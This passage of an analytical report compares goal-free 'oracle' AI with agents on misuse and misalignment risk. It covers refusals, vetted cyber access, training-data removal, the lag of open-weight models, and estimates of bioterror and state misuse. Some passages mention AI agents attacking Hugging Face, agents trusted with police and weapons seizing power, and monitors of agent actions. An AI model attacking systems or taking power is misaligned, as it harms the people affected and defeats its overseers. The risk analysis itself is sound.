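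A more precise rule would refuse fewer people, but malicious askers are so rare that even a very good rule would refuse mostly honest users. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones. Among the 100 million askers in the earlier example, it refuses about 99 malicious people and a million honest ones. Wrongful refusals may be acceptable on a few topics that hardly anyone needs to ask about, such as how to make a nerve agent, but they would be a serious loss across all of medicine.

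Refusals are also imperfect, because determined users can sometimes circumvent them.

### Vetted access

A developer can help more of its honest users by finding out who they are. Defenders then get advice that attackers don't, so the theorem's third condition no longer holds. In the treasure game, this moves the defender from 1/2 to 3/4.

Developers already restrict who can use their strongest models for computer security. These models can act as agents as well as answer questions, but the developer of an oracle would face the same problem of deciding who should have access. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. It later added more tiers and renamed the programme Daybreak. By August the programme had two main tiers, Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for advanced research and testing. OpenAI controls access through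 identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations.

Stronger models require more approval, as a guide to Daybreak by OpenAI shows:

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
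| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but generally only businesses can get Red. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access to customers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 and rates its security capabilities as Critical, a level above High. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These results would also be valuable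 to an attacker, so restricting who gets them first matters.

In the earlier example, vetting that kept out 99% of malicious askers would reduce the chance of a disaster from 63% to about 1%, if the rest were no more capable than average. But people who can pass a background check may be more skilled. If those who got through were ten times as likely to succeed, the chance would be about 10%. Someone could also steal an honest employee's credentials, which is why OpenAI requires hardware security keys for individual accounts.

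Vetting is easier in computer security than in many other fields, because a company can show that it owns a network and a developer can limit the company to testing that network. A biologist can't own a pathogen in this sense, and once she has learned how to make it more dangerous, nobody can limit where she uses the knowledge. Strict vetting also excludes honest users who lack institutional backing, such as independent researchers and small organisations in poor countries.

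An oracle could also try to identify malicious users during a conversation. Mattsson and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions that a real defender could answer easily, such as what the hostile colleague has already done. They also point out that an attacker could invent experiences, or behave well for several rounds to get one valuable answer. The method works only if the oracle can verify what users tell it or if pretending takes more effort than the answer is worth. Knowing more about its users would help the oracle judge them, but would reduce their privacy.

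### Removing hazardous knowledge from training data

Refusal and vetting both leave dangerous knowledge inside the model. A developer could instead remove documents on subjects such as weapon-making from the training data, so the model has less to reveal to anybody. This gives up some helpfulness too, but only on the removed subjects. Removal would do most to stop beginners, who don't know what is missing, while a state laboratory could fill the gap with its own experts and papers.

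The protection is weaker if the model can search for documents or read what a user supplies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of a model's value to novices lies in finding the right source. If so, removing that source from the training data helps only if the model can't find it elsewhere. A very intelligent oracle might also work out missing facts from related ones. For example, it might use general chemistry to predict a reaction whose description was deleted, and a developer can't delete the general chemistry too without making the oracle useless to chemists.

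Removing hazardous records from the training data could weaken Scientist AI's guardrail, which relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor trained without records of a certain toxin might not predict that an answer would help someone make it, and the guardrail would let the answer through. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the training data adversarially. Removing records for safety wouldn't be adversarial in intent, but developers would still have to check whether it had distorted the predictor's estimates of harm. One solution might be to keep two predictors, a public one trained without the hazardous records and a private one trained with them and used only to check answers. The private one would need strong protection against theft.

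### Open-weight models

All these safeguards depend on a developer who controls the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Of the three remedies, only removing hazardous knowledge before training still offers some protection after publication, though users can add the knowledge back.

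A company that restricts a dangerous capability therefore protects the public only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They measured ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

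The true lag may be longer. The estimate rises to six months if an open-weight model counts as having caught up only when its estimated score is higher than the closed model's. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more at scoring well on public ones. In addition, leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On computer security alone, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. AISI warns against applying this result to other fields and doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

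Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost about $46 with the best open-weight model it tested, compared with $85 for the closed models of similar ability.

Once attackers have an open-weight model with a certain capability, refusing the same capability to defenders does more harm than good. In the treasure game, a defender who knows nothing while the attacker knows everything has an expected payoff of 1/4, less than if nobody had an oracle. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The best policy may be to restrict a capability while it is new and then offer it more widely as open-weight models catch up, at least where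 defenders can use it as effectively as attackers can.

How much the delay helps depends on what defenders can finish in that time. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox within four months and people install the update, an attacker who later finds the flaw with an open-weight model gains almost nothing. But if a new biological threat required a vaccine that took two years to develop and produce, a six-month lead would leave people exposed for 18 months.

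## Does the total risk fall?

Building an AI without agency removes the danger that it will pursue goals of its own. The danger from its users remains, and may grow if more people use the AI. Whether an oracle makes the world safer depends on how these two risks compare.

Let *m* be the chance that an agent causes a catastrophe through misalignment over some period, and *u* the chance that people cause one by misusing it. If the two are independent, the agent's total risk is:

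1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *u*)

An oracle without goals has only its own misuse risk, *v*. Suppose that *m* is 5% and *u* is 2%, both invented figures. The agent's total risk is then 6.9%. An oracle with a *v* of 1.5% would be much safer, but one released so widely that *v* reached 8% would be more dangerous than the agent. The oracle is safer as long as its misuse risk is less than 4.9 percentage points above the agent's. That margin shrinks as *m* falls. If *m* were only 0.5%, the agent's total would be about 2.5%, and *v* would have to stay below that for the oracle to be safer.

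An oracle might have a lower misuse risk than an agent because its users have to do the work themselves. How much lower depends partly on how easy the oracle is to use, since a beginner gets less from a predictor than from an advisor. Wider release raises *v* by giving more people access to the oracle, and faster discovery raises it by producing dangerous knowledge before anyone has prepared for it, while defensive uses lower *v*.

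### When the two risks depend on each other

The formula treats misalignment and misuse as independent, but nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) therefore argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making an agent more obedient tends to lower the risk of misalignment and raise the risk of misuse. For example, training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to give a malicious user accurate dangerous information. They write about agents, but the argument seems to apply even more to an honest oracle, which has no values that might lead it to refuse.

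They also think the trade-off is avoidable in principle. If researchers could build an agent aligned with everyone's interests, not only its owner's, it would not help its owner harm other people, an advantage that a goal-free oracle lacks.

The fair comparison is therefore with the best agent the same effort could produce. In the table, which uses invented figures, better alignment lowers the agent's misalignment risk to 1% but doubles its misuse risk.

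| System | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Better-aligned agent | 1% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Oracle with restricted access | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Oracle with wide release | 0% | 8% | 8% |

An oracle with a *v* of 6% would be safer than the first agent but not the second.

Misuse can also make misalignment more damaging. A group that used agents to seize a country would have to trust them with its police and weapons, which would make it easier for the agents to take power themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) suggest in *Existential Terrorism* that after a major attack, a government might hurriedly remove the safeguards from a superintelligent AI so that it could hunt down the terrorists. An oracle could also start this chain of events by helping with the attack.

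The formula also assumes that the oracle replaces the agent, but a company that builds an oracle doesn't stop its competitors from building agents. If their agents still carry the 5% and 2% risks, adding an oracle with a *v* of 1.5% raises the world's total from 6.9% to 8.3%. To lower the total, the oracle would have to make those agents safer. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for this purpose. If the oracle halved the agents' misalignment risk, the total would fall to 5.9%.

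### How many people could start an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of any part of *v*. It estimates the yearly chance that "lone wolves" make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. "Lone wolves" here means one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

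Righetti multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and then by the share of those who could also obtain materials and avoid the police. This gives about 89,000 people in the world who could do all of this without further help from AI. Righetti then estimates how many of them would try in a given year, and assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. The resulting chance of an epidemic is 0.15% a year.

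In a second scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan the attack. The number of capable people rises to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the additional people are not trained biologists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try.

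Both estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the extra AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found nothing close to a ten-point gain, so on that evidence the models of mid-2025 didn't reach Righetti's second scenario, though newer models might. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups, and attacks with diseases that don't spread between people, so the total risk of biological misuse is probably higher than these figures suggest.

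Other forecasts give similar results. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of fixing failed experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question about 2028 and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Its median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after forecasters learned the laboratory trial's results.

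These forecasts cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they don't measure misuse alone. The forecasters also disagreed widely. Before they saw the trial's results, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

### Who has wanted to kill on this scale

Very few capable people would try to cause an epidemic, but nobody knows how few. Righetti estimates three attempts a year per 100 million people with science and engineering degrees. The estimate rests partly on a database that lists 13 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About two of the individuals with such degrees seemed likely to have chosen an epidemic disease if they could have made one.

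The public record may miss many attempts. Newspapers and court records show about eight incidents involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If attempts to make a virus are as badly undercounted, the real risk could be 30 times what the record implies.

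Bostrom guessed that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy civilisation. At exactly one in a million, Righetti's 981,000 capable people would include about one willing person. Righetti's figures imply an attempt roughly every 20 years. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a person may be willing for decades and never make an attempt.

Most terrorists have good reasons not to want an epidemic. Many want publicity for a cause, which they can get with a bomb. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Lone attackers may worry less about contagion because they have fewer allies to protect.

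Some people and groups have wanted far more deaths. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe people who believe that the corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, as members of Aum Shinrikyo did. Some extreme environmentalists want humanity to disappear so that other species can flourish. In 1989 *Earth First! Journal* printed a notice calling for research on a virus that would wipe out only humans.

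Negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could also lead someone to this aim, because a strong version implies that it would be kind to end all human life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted this view. Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also points to people who belong to no movement and want to kill as many others as possible before they die, as some school shooters do.

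Even these people don't all want extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. The environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few chosen revolutionaries, so it needed a method that spared its own members and left the planet habitable. An oracle that could tell such a group how to protect its members might remove one of its reasons to hold back.

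None of these groups had the means. Righetti cites a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots, in which terrorists tried to obtain a weapon 581 times and succeeded 263 times. But only 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them, and obtaining an agent is far easier than killing millions with it. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that groups that wanted to end humanity have had far more ambition than ability. They consider terrorists extremely unlikely to cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation in the near to medium term.

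An oracle could weaken the reason they give for this. Among eight billion people, a few will almost certainly want to destroy the world, but one person can rarely do it alone. A group has more skills, but nearly all its members have to share the aim, and few ideologies can unite people around it. If an oracle supplied the expertise of several accomplices, a single person would no longer need to find them.

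Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask in *Who Should We Fear More* whether powerful organisations or numerous weak individuals are the greater biological danger. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and more powerful attackers are more likely to complete each one. A powerful organisation is the most likely attacker when there are many steps, even though weak individuals are far more numerous. With few steps, an attack quickly becomes more likely to come from one of the weak individuals.

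Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and that ten organisations each have a 90% chance of completing any step, while 100,000 individuals each have a 30% chance. If all of them try, an average of about 3.5 organisations and 0.6 individuals succeed. If an oracle cuts the attack to five steps, the averages rise to about six organisations and 243 individuals. An oracle that makes a weapon simpler to build therefore adds most to the danger from less capable people, whom nobody had thought it necessary to watch.

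### States and small ruling groups

States have much more money and skill than lone attackers. By Righetti's figures, the Soviet biological weapons programme cost about $35 billion and the American one $700 million, compared with $10,000 to $1 million for the individuals in the model. Yet researchers have studied lone attackers more. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. They complain that this focus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

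A state already employs experts, so basic instructions add little to what it can do. It would gain more from new designs, such as a disease that only its own population had a vaccine for. Most governments fear retaliation and want to survive, which gives them a strong reason not to use such a weapon. But they might still build it and lose control of it in an accident or a war.

A ruling group could also use an oracle to stay in power without killing many people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that people with sole control of a superhuman AI could take over secretly, or manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders. They have in mind an agent that obeys its owners. An oracle would give its owners less power than such an agent, because they would still need soldiers and officials to carry out its advice, and those people could refuse.

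However, an oracle could help rulers choose whom to rely on. Rulers often lose power because they misjudge their own side, for example by trusting a general who is planning a coup. Accurate forecasts of who will defect, which protests will spread and which concessions will satisfy people could prevent many of these mistakes. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If an oracle cut that chance to 0.5%, the average would be 200 years. A regime that lasted that long could do immense harm even if it never committed a massacre.

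The owners could also influence everyone else's answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might engineer the predictor's prior or data so that even accurate training steers events toward harm. A government that selected the data could offer the public an oracle that favoured the government's version of events. The oracle would have no hidden goals, and independent researchers would have to examine the data to find the bias.

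Wider release reduces the risk from a government, which gains less from its own oracle if journalists, opposition parties and other countries have good ones too, but it increases the risk from lone attackers because more of them get one. The table uses invented figures to show how this could work.

| Release | Attacks by individuals | Lasting rule by a small group | Total misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
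| One government only | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Many vetted institutions | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Anyone | 6% | 1% | 6.9% |

In this example, the safest choice is to give many independent institutions access without opening the oracle to everybody. With different figures, either extreme could be safest. A developer who considered only terrorism would choose the first row and might create the greater danger.

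### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders can use an oracle to develop vaccines, recognise outbreaks sooner and find flaws in software before criminals do. This could prevent disasters that would have happened without any AI, such as a natural pandemic. The formula for total risk leaves this benefit out because it includes only the catastrophes that AI causes.

In Righetti's model, expected deaths from lone attackers rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 in the scenario with AI. As a rough estimate, defences would therefore have to prevent six in seven deaths to cancel the increase. No single defence has to be nearly perfect, because the effects of separate defences multiply. If better controls stopped 60% of attacks, and faster vaccines and quarantine prevented 65% of the deaths from the rest, about 14% of the deaths would remain, which is just low enough.

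These controls could be improved. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence has to obtain the right DNA, and many companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Righetti reports that some companies don't check at all, and that there is no good way to catch a buyer who orders many small pieces from several suppliers. An oracle could estimate what the pieces in a set of orders would make if joined together, but only if the companies shared their records. Attackers could also ask an oracle how to disguise their orders.

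The best recent evidence on both sides comes from computer security. GPT-6 Cyber's results on Firefox and the Linux kernel show that AI can find flaws quickly, which helps whoever acts first. A large company can update its browser within days, but a hospital may run old equipment that nobody can update safely. AI may therefore help defenders more than attackers when software is popular, and attackers more when systems are neglected.

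Monitoring AI agents is perhaps the most promising defensive use, because agents work too fast for people to check every action. A separate predictor that estimated the harm from each action might have stopped some of OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that Scientist AI could do this. A monitor would also have to recognise a harmful plan spread over thousands of messages that each look harmless.

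Attackers have some lasting advantages. They choose the target and the time, so defenders have to protect everything they value. An attacker needs only one method that works, but a vaccine has to pass trials and reach billions of people. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that an attack can also damage later defences. If terrorists used an engineered disease, governments might restrict biological research so severely that scientists would lack the tools to fight the next pandemic.

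The answer probably differs by field, and it also depends on how long defenders have the oracle before attackers get it.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers have measured parts of the comparison, mostly what AI can do. Estimates of what people would do with it and how much damage would follow are largely guesses.

| Input | Best evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success in a laboratory | One large randomised trial with models from mid-2025 | The effect of newer models, and success without a supplied laboratory |
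| AI's ability to find software flaws | Tests by developers and government researchers | Whether repairs reach users before attackers strike |
| Number of people who would attempt mass killing | Case studies and databases of past plots | How many plots went unrecorded, and how many more people would try if it were easier |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Expert judgement and past natural outbreaks | Nearly everything about an engineered virus |
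| Chance of catastrophe from misaligned agents | Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face | Whether more capable agents would cause far greater harm |
| Lasting power for an oracle's owners | Arguments about how rulers keep control | The whole probability |

More laboratory trials would improve the figure in the first row within a year or two. The number of people who would attempt mass killing is harder to estimate, though governments may have better information than researchers, since police don't publicise every plot they stop.

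The risks of the oracle and the agent also have to be compared for the same kind of harm. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths, while many warnings about misaligned agents concern extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Suppose the widely released oracle has an 8% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and one such disaster in a thousand leads to extinction. Its extinction risk is then 0.008%. If half of the agent's 5% misalignment risk is a risk of extinction, the agent's extinction risk is 2.5%, or about 300 times higher. Somebody who mainly wants humanity to survive would then prefer the oracle, even though it is more likely than the agent to cause a disaster that kills a million people.
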